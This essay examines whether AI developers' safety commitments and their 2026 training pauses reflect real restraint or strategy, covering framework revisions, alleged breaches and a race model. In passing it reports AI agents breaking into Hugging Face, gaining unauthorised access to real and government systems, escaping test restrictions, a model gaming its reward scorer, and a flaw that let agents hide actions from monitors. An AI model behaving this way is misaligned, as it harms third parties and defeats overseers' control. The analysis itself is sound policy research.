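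Wang and colleagues gave companies points only for evidence they had published themselves by the end of 2024. They used no leaks, news reports or outside analysis, although only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The scores could therefore be too low for secretive companies, since a company that protected its model weights well but said nothing about it scored zero. They could also be too high for companies with hidden breaches, since publishing a good policy and then ignoring it would have earned full marks.

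Secrecy matters most for the commitment to protect model weights, on which the average was only 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. If companies had published a third of the protections they had in place, the true figure would be about 50 per cent. They have a good reason for some secrecy, since details of a security system can help a thief. But at least one company had published evidence on each of the three indicators for weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more. The average is also slightly uncertain, because one version of the results gives Palantir full marks instead of none, which raises the average to 22.9 per cent.

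Some of the high scores are also hard to interpret. The average for watermarking, which helps people recognise AI-generated sound and images, was 92 per cent, but half the companies made no models that produce sound or images and so received most of their points automatically. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do. Such reporting is also good advertising, so the companies, like states that sign shallow treaties, would probably have done it without promising to.

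The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. Apple, which had less than six months between signing and the cut-off date, scored 13.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap between the July and September groups, because both had more than 15 months to publish evidence. They suggest that the commitments suited the July group's existing business practices better.

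Individual companies' scores support this. Six of the seven early signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety frameworks, and those six averaged 74.4 per cent. Inflection, the seventh, scored 36.7 per cent, below the later group's average. Signing early therefore seems to matter less than being a large developer of leading models. Early and late joiners of the American electricity programme also differed before they made any commitments.

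All of these scores come from one date, so they cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. Showing that would require scores from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that never signed.

### How developers rewrote their frameworks

The White House commitments have stayed the same since companies signed them, but developers can revise their own safety frameworks whenever they like. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of these frameworks to find out what changed and whether the developers pointed out the changes.

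For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu looked for the passage in the later one that dealt with the same matter. A commitment could be anything from a firm promise to a statement that the company might do something. A change was material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For example, Microsoft first promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and later at least every twelve months, which Zhu counted as a weakening.

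The study covers 710 commitments in 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75 per cent) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The 230 include some that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which Zhu counted as weakened. Without them, the share is 70 per cent.

The 75 per cent also leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. If additions count as material changes, just under half of the changes were weakenings. Both figures weight every commitment equally, so a promise to stop training a dangerous model counts the same as a promise to hold a meeting. Counting clauses can show that developers loosened their existing promises more often than they tightened them, but not whether a framework as a whole became better or worse.

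Zhu then checked whether each developer's own account of a revision told readers about every change and its direction. Developers published such accounts for eight of the 12 revisions; the other four were all by xAI. The eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64 per cent) were not clearly identified in the accounts. The accounts mentioned the general subject of 134 of these changes and omitted the other 118, or 30 per cent of all 392, entirely.

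| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Developer's account of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause scaling or delay release if safeguards fall behind | Act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime | No mention |
| OpenAI | Continue to give outside researchers and governments access for testing | May use third-party evaluation at its discretion | No mention |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold: AI progress speeds up substantially, for example to double the 2020–2024 rate | Threshold: AI progress speeds up substantially from historical rates | Described its thresholds as "sharpened" |
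| Meta | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Clear statement |
| xAI | Release a model only if it lies less than half the time on a set test | Apply general criteria for acceptable risk | No account |

The accounts failed to clearly identify 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. Zhu considers two explanations, specialisation and display. Under specialisation, the people who write the account know which changes they intended and overlook the rest. That would leave gaps, but there is no obvious reason for the gaps to favour the company. Under display, which resembles Meyer and Rowan's decoupling, a company that wants to look responsible announces new safeguards and says less about the ones it has loosened. Zhu thinks the difference fits display better, but does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who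 write these accounts may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures.

The evidence for display is weaker than it looks from those two percentages. When only complete omissions are counted, the figures are 33 per cent for weakenings and 30 per cent for strengthenings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers seem to have described weakenings more vaguely, but not to have left them out more often. Zhu's test of the larger gap also treats every change as independent, although the same people probably drafted many of the changes in each revision.

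Another limitation is that no second person coded the changes independently. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, assisted with the first round of coding, and Zhu, who had written the coding rules, settled the disputed cases. Other Claude models then checked a sample. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and whether they weakened or strengthened commitments, but much less on how clearly the developer had announced them. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes that developers' accounts missed completely fell from 53 to 30 per cent, while the share they did not clearly identify fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. The finding that most changes weakened commitments is therefore more reliable than the findings about disclosure.

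This result also doesn't depend on any one company. Without Anthropic, whose two revisions account for many of the changes, 67 per cent of the remaining changes still weaken the rules. But Zhu doesn't compare AI developers' rules with other kinds of standard, so it is unclear whether the developers are unusual in how they revise their rules or describe the revisions.

### The promise to pause

The most demanding promise in these frameworks was to stop developing or releasing a model if the company could not make it safe enough. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause scaling (training larger and more capable models) or delay new models whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

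Anthropic weakened this promise in two steps. In October 2024 it replaced the general commitment with a promise to reduce risk promptly while it put the required safeguards in place. It could use quicker or simpler measures if they gave the same level of assurance. It kept a narrower promise to pause training if the model being trained was about as capable as one that already needed stricter security.

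In February 2026 Anthropic removed that promise too. It now commits to delaying a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. A later version of the policy makes clear that Anthropic may still choose to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it could not make a convincing case for other companies or governments to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that model weights could not currently be protected against the most capable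 state attackers.

Anthropic replaced the pause with goals that it describes as public but not binding, and with reports every three to six months on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances. These measures may help outsiders judge the company, but they don't oblige it to pause.

Other developers have also made their commitments depend on what competitors do. In the second version of its framework, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection, and it listed this change openly. When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model, the third version of its framework lets it consider how much risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Zhu found no such provision in the previous version.

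The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, as Axios notes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The grades depend on judgement, and a different panel might have been more generous.

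The conclusion about pauses depends less on the panel, because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks. The passages Zhu cites support it most clearly for Anthropic. They show that the other three companies also relaxed their conditions for releasing dangerous models, but a promise to hold back a release is different from a promise to stop training. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before developers paused training later that summer.

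### A cheap promise or a conditional one?

One reading of Anthropic's change is that the company stood by its promise to pause only while the promise was easy to keep, and dropped it before it became difficult. Anthropic says that it could introduce its current safeguards "at reasonable costs" but that this may not be true of the next level. Gallagher reports that the policy writers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Gallagher also reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained the change by saying the company could not bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead".

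In the earlier sum, the cost of complying, *c*, includes the business a developer would lose to rivals during a pause, so it rises as competition intensifies. Anthropic's decision suggests that its own values and outsiders' approval together mattered less to it than the expected cost of a pause. They might still matter a great deal, since a long pause could threaten the company's survival.

The other reading is that the promise was always conditional and Anthropic revised it when conditions changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its author's personal view of the change, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the post concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

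*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. An earlier description of such promises said that a developer would delay its work "if needed" until it had the right safeguards. A commenter on another website's version of the personal post thought it would be strange to read this as meaning that the developer would delay only if its rivals did too. A warning elsewhere in a policy may give a company the right to change a promise, but customers and employees who relied on the plain wording still have reason to complain.

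The claim that Anthropic responded to new evidence is only partly convincing. The company had learned from experience that its tests gave ambiguous results, and governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. But by its own account, it already recognised when it first wrote the policy that one company would probably find some later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments would help by the time it needed those safeguards.

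Anthropic's openness counts in its favour. A purely calculating company might have kept the promise in its policy and avoided a pause by always finding that its models were below the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, told Gallagher that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to reach such findings. Karnofsky does not believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. If he is right, Anthropic gave up a promise that it might otherwise have kept only on paper.

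A developer may also make its promise conditional because it cares about safety. Suppose ten plants discharge a solvent into the same river, and one can stop only by closing. If its customers then bought from the other nine, those plants would discharge more solvent to meet the demand, and closing would not help the river. A manager who cared about the river might therefore promise to close only if the others did, but so might one who cared only about profit and expected that the others never would. The condition therefore does not show which motive the manager had.

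The two readings are therefore compatible. Anthropic may have been entitled to revise its promise and still have done so because it expected the promise to become too burdensome to keep. Its decision shows that outsiders could not count on the promise to pause when pausing would put the company at a competitive disadvantage. By the definition of internalised compliance, Anthropic had not internalised the duty to pause to that extent, whatever its managers thought about safety.

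### Promises that companies kept

Anthropic kept some promises that required real work. Its framework sets out AI Safety Levels, which are safeguards for models of increasing capability. In May 2025 it applied the third level, ASL-3, to relevant models. To do so, it developed filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it takes such precautions even when it cannot be sure that a model has crossed the capability threshold.

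This is better evidence of commitment than a policy that never affects a product, because Anthropic had to pay for the safeguards. But it gives no figures for the cost, and customers may also have valued the protection. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies introduced similar filters, which would have reduced any competitive disadvantage. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had kept the promise even as it lost an important customer or fell behind a rival.

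Anthropic also kept a promise to report on the risk of its models sabotaging its work. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it could not confidently rule out that future models would cross one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and it promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026 it published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6, although it had decided that the model was below the threshold. This was more than its framework required, though a report is a much smaller burden than a pause.

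It has also admitted mistakes. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed one set of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Outsiders would have struggled to discover the second problem. A company that cared only about its record would have had some reason to keep quiet, though small admissions can also make a company look more trustworthy.

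### Alleged breaches

The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, has accused several developers of breaking rules that were still in force. Gallagher describes the main cases.

The accusation against xAI is the easiest to check, because its framework set a numerical limit. xAI said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing this rule in August 2025, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, arguing that the rule didn't apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit, though a single result like this could be a coincidence.

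The case against OpenAI concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released in February 2026 and classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording of its commitment was ambiguous and it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

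Google released an updated version of its Deep Think system the same month. The company's framework required new tests after a material increase in performance, and the system scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning test. Google said the existing tests applied because the system ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the Deep Think release, it released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own safety document. Gallagher suspects, based only on the timing and the score, that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

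In all three cases the company decided what its own rule meant. Some disagreement about what new rules mean is inevitable, and the Midas Project may overlook cases in which developers complied without trouble. Still, the interpretations would be easier to trust if the companies had published them before they had a model to release.

### Which version of a promise should count?

A developer can have a perfect record of following its framework because it loosened the rules it would otherwise have broken. After Anthropic finished its tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic reasonably argued that the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests, but the change also made the rule easier to follow, since the same delay would have been well within the new limit.

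On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic began to apply ASL-3 the same month. It may have met the narrowed standard, but that is not evidence that it could have met the earlier one.

Suppose a developer made 20 promises in 2023. By 2026 it has kept 12 as first written, loosened five and deleted three, and it follows all five loosened versions. An auditor using the 2026 framework will find that the developer keeps all 17 of its promises, or 100 per cent. An auditor using the 2023 framework will find that it keeps 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. If the developer also adds ten easy promises and keeps them, the first auditor will count 27 kept promises, while the second auditor's score will not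 change.

Researchers should therefore score a developer's conduct against its original promise, even if they also report how well it follows the current one. They should score new promises separately, from the date the developer made them. Otherwise a developer could hide that it had dropped a demanding promise by adding many easy ones.

Scoring a developer against the original text would still treat a sensible correction the same as a retreat. To distinguish them, a researcher could record whether the developer changed the rule before or after it became difficult to follow, and whether the developer already knew the reason for the change when it made the promise. Anthropic extended its testing interval after missing a deadline. It withdrew its promise to pause before it had to decide whether to keep it, partly for a reason it had recognised from the start.

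The Seoul commitments are useful here because no single developer can rewrite them. Developers promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks remain above the threshold, with no exception for what competitors do. But each developer sets its own thresholds, so it could keep the promise by raising a threshold or making it vaguer. When Google DeepMind dropped the figure from its threshold for AI progress, it made that threshold harder for outsiders to apply. A fair test would use the thresholds each developer first published.

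## What do the AI developers' pauses of 2026 show about their motives?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta stopped or delayed some work on their most capable AI models, although no law required it. Anthropic did so only months after it withdrew its promise to pause. A developer loses time and revenue when it stops work, so a pause may reveal more about its motives than a published policy does. How much it reveals depends on what the developer stood to lose by continuing.

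### When a cost reveals a motive

Any firm can claim to care about safety, so outsiders look for costly signals, which are actions that only firms that really care will take, as Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* explains.

The earlier sum shows how expensive such a signal has to be. Let *c* be the cost of a pause, *s* what the developer gains from outsiders by pausing, including any penalties it avoids, and *m* the weight it gives to safety for its own sake. A calculating developer pauses if *c* is less than *s*, and a committed one if *c* is less than *s* + *m*. Only the committed developer pauses when

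*s* < *c* < *s* + *m*.

Suppose a pause costs $300 million and brings $100 million of goodwill. A committed developer, which also values the safety benefit at $250 million, would pause, while a calculating developer, which counts only the financial effects, would carry on. Now suppose the developer's AI system has just broken into another company's computers, and pausing would also avert lawsuits and lost contracts worth $400 million. Both kinds of developer would pause, so outsiders could not infer their motives from the pause.

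Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a study for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They used four mechanisms from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). Tying hands means making a public promise that is costly only if the sender breaks it. The sender bears sunk costs at the start and instalment costs over time. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can recover some of them later. A pause is mainly a sunk cost, because the developer cannot get the lost weeks back. Better computer security is closer to a reducible cost, since it also protects the developer's own models from theft, and a calculating firm would buy much of it anyway.

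One of their case studies compares Anthropic, which held back its chatbot, Claude, until a competitor had released a similar product, with OpenAI, which published a long account of GPT-4's risks when it released that model. Imbrie and his colleagues thought Anthropic had sent the more convincing signal. Anthropic probably lost attention and investment by waiting, whereas OpenAI gave up little by publishing a document. But outsiders could not tell how much of the delay was due to caution and how much to the product being unfinished.

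*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls a related problem "fakeability", meaning how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it implies. A training pause is fairly easy to fake because outsiders cannot see what runs on a developer's computers. Most of what outsiders know about the pauses of 2026 comes from the developers themselves.

### Restraint or prudence

On the internalised reading, the developers gave up time and revenue because their own tests showed that their models were not safe enough. On the strategic reading, they paused after public incidents, when investigators were asking questions, share sales were approaching, and restraint was also good for business.

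The investigations explain some decisions better than others. Axios reported in September that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, had begun looking into the large developers before OpenAI disclosed its part in a July attack. Senator Josh Hawley opened his inquiry into OpenAI only in September, so it cannot have caused the company's August decisions, though managers may have expected something like it.

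The companies' expected stock market listings favour neither reading. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list. Investors dislike both lawsuits and late products, so a coming listing could have discouraged a pause as easily as encouraged one.

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. It stopped running its leading models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, on its latest models intended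 for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, then restarted it under new security requirements.

The timing favours the strategic reading. Another break-in could have harmed OpenAI far more than the loss of two weeks of training, so even a calculating firm would probably have stopped to repair its defences.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra, its next model, is better evidence of internalised compliance. On 7 August the company said that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and slowed the model's release. Astra had taken no part in the July attack, and the warning came from OpenAI's own evaluations. The company could have interpreted ambiguous results in its own favour, as Karnofsky feared Anthropic's old promise encouraged Anthropic to do. It also told the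 White House of the delay voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But after July, any hacking by a new OpenAI model would have been especially damaging to the company. On 1 September OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, so it had delayed the product by some weeks without having to abandon it.

OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gives no total. It does estimate that monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to run. Monitoring is a recurring expense, so if OpenAI is still doing this much of it in two years, when customers and senators have lost interest, that will be better evidence of commitment than the pause was.

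OpenAI had also restricted a model earlier for reasons of its own. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes how the company suspended access to an internal model built for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model had failed in ways that existing tests had missed. Few outsiders could have known about these failures, which favours the internalised reading. But the model was not yet on sale, so OpenAI may have given up little by suspending access.

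### What Anthropic stopped, and when it said so

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run by outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company then halted outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly halted its own tests too. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These are the simulated settings in which models practise. Outside tests resumed once testers had adopted new precautions, such as cutting off the internet by default and monitoring the model in real time. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed too, but some environments stayed paused until staff had checked them by hand or improved the automatic monitoring.

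The halted tests are not evidence for either internalised or strategic compliance. Tests of hacking ability earn no revenue, and a firm that wanted less scrutiny might welcome a break from them. The training pause was a real sacrifice, though its size is unknown.

Anthropic did not publicise the training pause while it was deciding what to restart. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) points out that outsiders learned of the training pause from the later post. A firm pausing mainly to impress people would have announced it sooner. But silence avoided alarming customers, and by the time Anthropic published, OpenAI had made pausing look responsible.

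Anthropic paused in the summer because of what its models had already done. It later acknowledged that its checks before release had not warned it of such serious misbehaviour, so the pause does not fit well with the claim that developers acted because their own tests failed.

Its decisions earlier in the year are more informative, because they came before the July incidents raised the pressure. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, a model that had begun to earn rewards by tricking the scoring system. In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Teams had to meet strict conditions before returning to their old work, and most had done so by early summer.

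A calculating developer might have taken some of these steps too, because a model that cheats in training may also cheat customers, and Anthropic feared that well-resourced attackers would target Mythos. This account of the steps comes from a post that Anthropic published after the July incidents, when it had good reason to show that it had been careful all along. Records from April would show the reasons managers gave before they had to defend themselves.

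### The September pause

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported on Saturday 26 September that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites. This looks like strong evidence for the strategic reading.

OpenAI later traced its pause to an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start at about 20 September, five days before the disclosure. If that date is right, the news coverage cannot have prompted the pause. But OpenAI may have counted from when it stopped the affected training run, and halted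 the rest later. Its computer logs would show when each run stopped.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also decided not to resume training the affected model. Abandoning a model is a larger sacrifice than delaying one, unless the model was an experiment that OpenAI never expected to sell.

For the other models, OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research systems. They escaped by finding unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. It also barred internet access during training. OpenAI told the public on 23 October that work had restarted three weeks earlier, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. During those three weeks, outsiders could have thought the pause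 was still in force and credited OpenAI with restraint it was no longer exercising. The delay in telling the public may have an innocent explanation, since the makers of the faulty software needed time to correct it before anyone published details.

OpenAI set the condition for restarting and was also the one to decide that the condition had been met. On 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

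### A shelved model and a delayed one

Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. This decision fits the internalised reading best of any that year, because OpenAI gave up a planned product over a failed test of its own. But it came within days of the September pause, when another runaway agent would have been disastrous for the company. Customers would also be reluctant to pay for a model that exceeds its instructions.

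Meta's delay is much harder to interpret. In mid-September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company had held back its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so it served as an example of companies handling such concerns without one. An outsider would need to know what Meta's tests had found and how long the delay lasted before treating it as evidence of either internalised or strategic compliance.

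### Why one firm's pledge may achieve little

A developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival without making the world much safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this problem with three competing developers. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

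At full speed, each developer spends half its computing power on research and the race takes 18 months. This carries a 75 per cent chance of a catastrophe that destroys all three firms' prospects. Gan takes these figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrations. Going more slowly is safer in the model because safety research has more time to catch up.

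Suppose one developer considers finishing a month later. This costs it 0.25 per cent of the value of its stake because the money arrives later, and another 2.5 per cent because a rival becomes more likely to win the market. Its own models account for only a third of the total danger, so slowing down alone brings only a third of the benefit of everyone slowing down. It therefore accepts the delay only if

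*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *V* is the reduction in cumulative risk if all the developers took another month, *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is the effect of a month's lead on the odds of winning, and *π* is the winner's share of the industry's value. With Gan's values (*N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 per cent, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5), the right-hand side is about 8.3 per cent. If one rule slowed all three firms equally, none would fall behind the others, and a month's delay would be worthwhile for them whenever *V* exceeded 0.25 per cent.

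| Who slows down | Length of the race for those who slow | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 75% |
| One developer | 69 months | 57% |
| All three, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

When one developer slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to research only from 50 to 35 per cent. Slowing alone achieves about 27 per cent of the common rule's reduction in risk. By the model's formulas, it also lowers the developer's chance of winning the market from one in three to about 1 per cent.

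Even so, a developer that believed these figures and cared enough might accept commercial ruin to cut the risk from 75 to 57 per cent. But Gan treats all three firms as equally dangerous. A developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals might expect its withdrawal to increase the risk, and Anthropic made a similar argument when it gave up its promise to pause.

The model also assumes part of what it is meant to explain. Gan chose *κ* so that the developers would spend half their computing power on research, and left out the revenue they earn from customers during the race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a month's delay has to reduce risk by only 1.7 per cent to be worthwhile for a racing developer, though that is still about seven times the reduction needed under a common rule. Rivals may slow down or speed up when one firm holds back,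 depending on how valuable the prize is.

The same formulas suggest that the pauses of 2026 reduced a developer's chance of winning much less than the pause Anthropic had once promised would have. If a two-week pause delays a developer by two weeks, the developer's chance of winning against two evenly matched rivals falls from 33.3 to about 32.6 per cent. A year's delay would reduce it to about 17 per cent. A developer could sincerely accept a two-week delay and still refuse a year-long one.

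In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) give two reasons why a signal sent now may not predict later conduct. They write about governments, but both reasons also apply to firms. The gains from breaking a promise may grow until they far exceed the loss that once made it credible. The people in charge, or their aims, may also change. For example, a stock market listing could give a developer new owners who value growth more than its founders did.

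For the same reason, a broken promise does not prove that a developer was insincere when it made it. Suppose that, under strong competition, a sincere developer would break 60 per cent of its promises to pause and a calculating one would break 90 per cent. If outsiders initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the developer was sincere, a breach should lower their estimate only to 40 per cent. They could not count on either kind of developer to keep such a promise under strong competition.

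### Trying to change the race

A developer that would fall too far behind if it slowed down alone may ask for rules that also bind its rivals. In its August post, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace as soon as possible. Many of Anthropic's employees and some senior leaders had signed a letter asking for greater coordination. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for coordinated pacing and for outside evaluators working inside the companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow down.

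Calls for a slowdown are easy to make insincerely. President Trump said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", so a developer could ask for a slowdown with little risk that it would happen. The leading developers might also benefit from a coordinated pace that preserved their lead.

A request for a specific law is somewhat more informative. OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models, to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The amendment would make it harder for OpenAI to drop its monitoring when competition intensified. But OpenAI already pays for much of this monitoring, so the amendment would raise its rivals' costs more than its own.

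On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Its text leaves open the possibility that these steps will become law, but it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

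In Gan's model, the accord can therefore make the race safer but not slower. If every developer raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. Without a rule on speed, developers would cancel part of the safety gain by racing harder, raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 per cent. The model cannot show how well the accord's audits will work.

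An agreement to limit speed would be harder to arrange because competitors that jointly limit their research may break competition law. Each firm would also gain by secretly going faster than the rest, so the others would need a way to check its speed. Making the accord's four steps compulsory would not solve either problem, and a developer that wanted to slow down would still have to expect its rivals to carry on.

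## What evidence would separate the two in AI developers?

The river regulator had 1,000 plants to compare, but only about a dozen AI developers have published a safety framework, too few for averages to be much use. Suppose six developers accepted outside reviews and six did not, and reviews raised a developer's chance of keeping a certain promise from 60 to 80 per cent. A standard test for small samples would detect the difference only about once in 100 attempts.

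Conditions also change quickly. A developer may test its 2026 model for longer than its 2024 model simply because the newer one can do more. The records that would explain the change are mostly private. Many promises, such as one to reduce a risk promptly, are also too vague for anyone to prove that a developer broke them.

Researchers can therefore learn more by comparing a developer with itself over a few months in which the pressure on it changes but its models and managers hardly do. The result would apply only to that developer, and the researchers would have to decide in advance which promise to examine and what counts as breaking it.

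### Days the developer does not choose

An evaluator could pick dates at random and check whether a monitor was running on every AI agent, who could reach the model weights, and how long staff took to look at alerts. Hospital auditors have to stand on the ward to count, but computers keep logs, so an evaluator who arrives in June can ask for the records of a random day in March. By then the developer can no longer change how it behaved that day. If monitoring had failed on 5 per cent of days, a random sample of 59 days would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one day when it failed.

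If a developer's monitoring is worse on random days than around announced reviews, and ordinary breakdowns don't explain the difference, that suggests strategic compliance. Monitoring that is equally good at both times is weaker evidence of internalised compliance, because a developer might leave its monitors on to avoid the trouble of switching them on and off.

A developer could cheat on this check by deleting logs, or by running its riskiest work on computers that the logs don't cover. The evaluator could guard against that by comparing the logs with records of computing use. If the hardware did 100 hours of work and the logs account for only 80, the developer would have to explain the other 20.

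### Models that only staff use

A developer that cares mainly about appearances can be expected to take more care with the models it sells than with those it uses only internally, because customers and reporters rarely see the internal ones. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged a similar difference when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately omits or removes them in experiments and training. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

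Part of this difference has an innocent explanation. KQED reports that OpenAI had switched off the safety filters to measure accurately how well its models could hack. An evaluator should therefore compare how well the developer contained and monitored its models, not whether the models had the same filters. A model without filters arguably needs closer monitoring. By the state's account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If that is right, it shows neglect, but it would show calculation only if managers had known that the monitoring was thin and had decided to spend the money elsewhere.

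The state has yet to prove these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major developer has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

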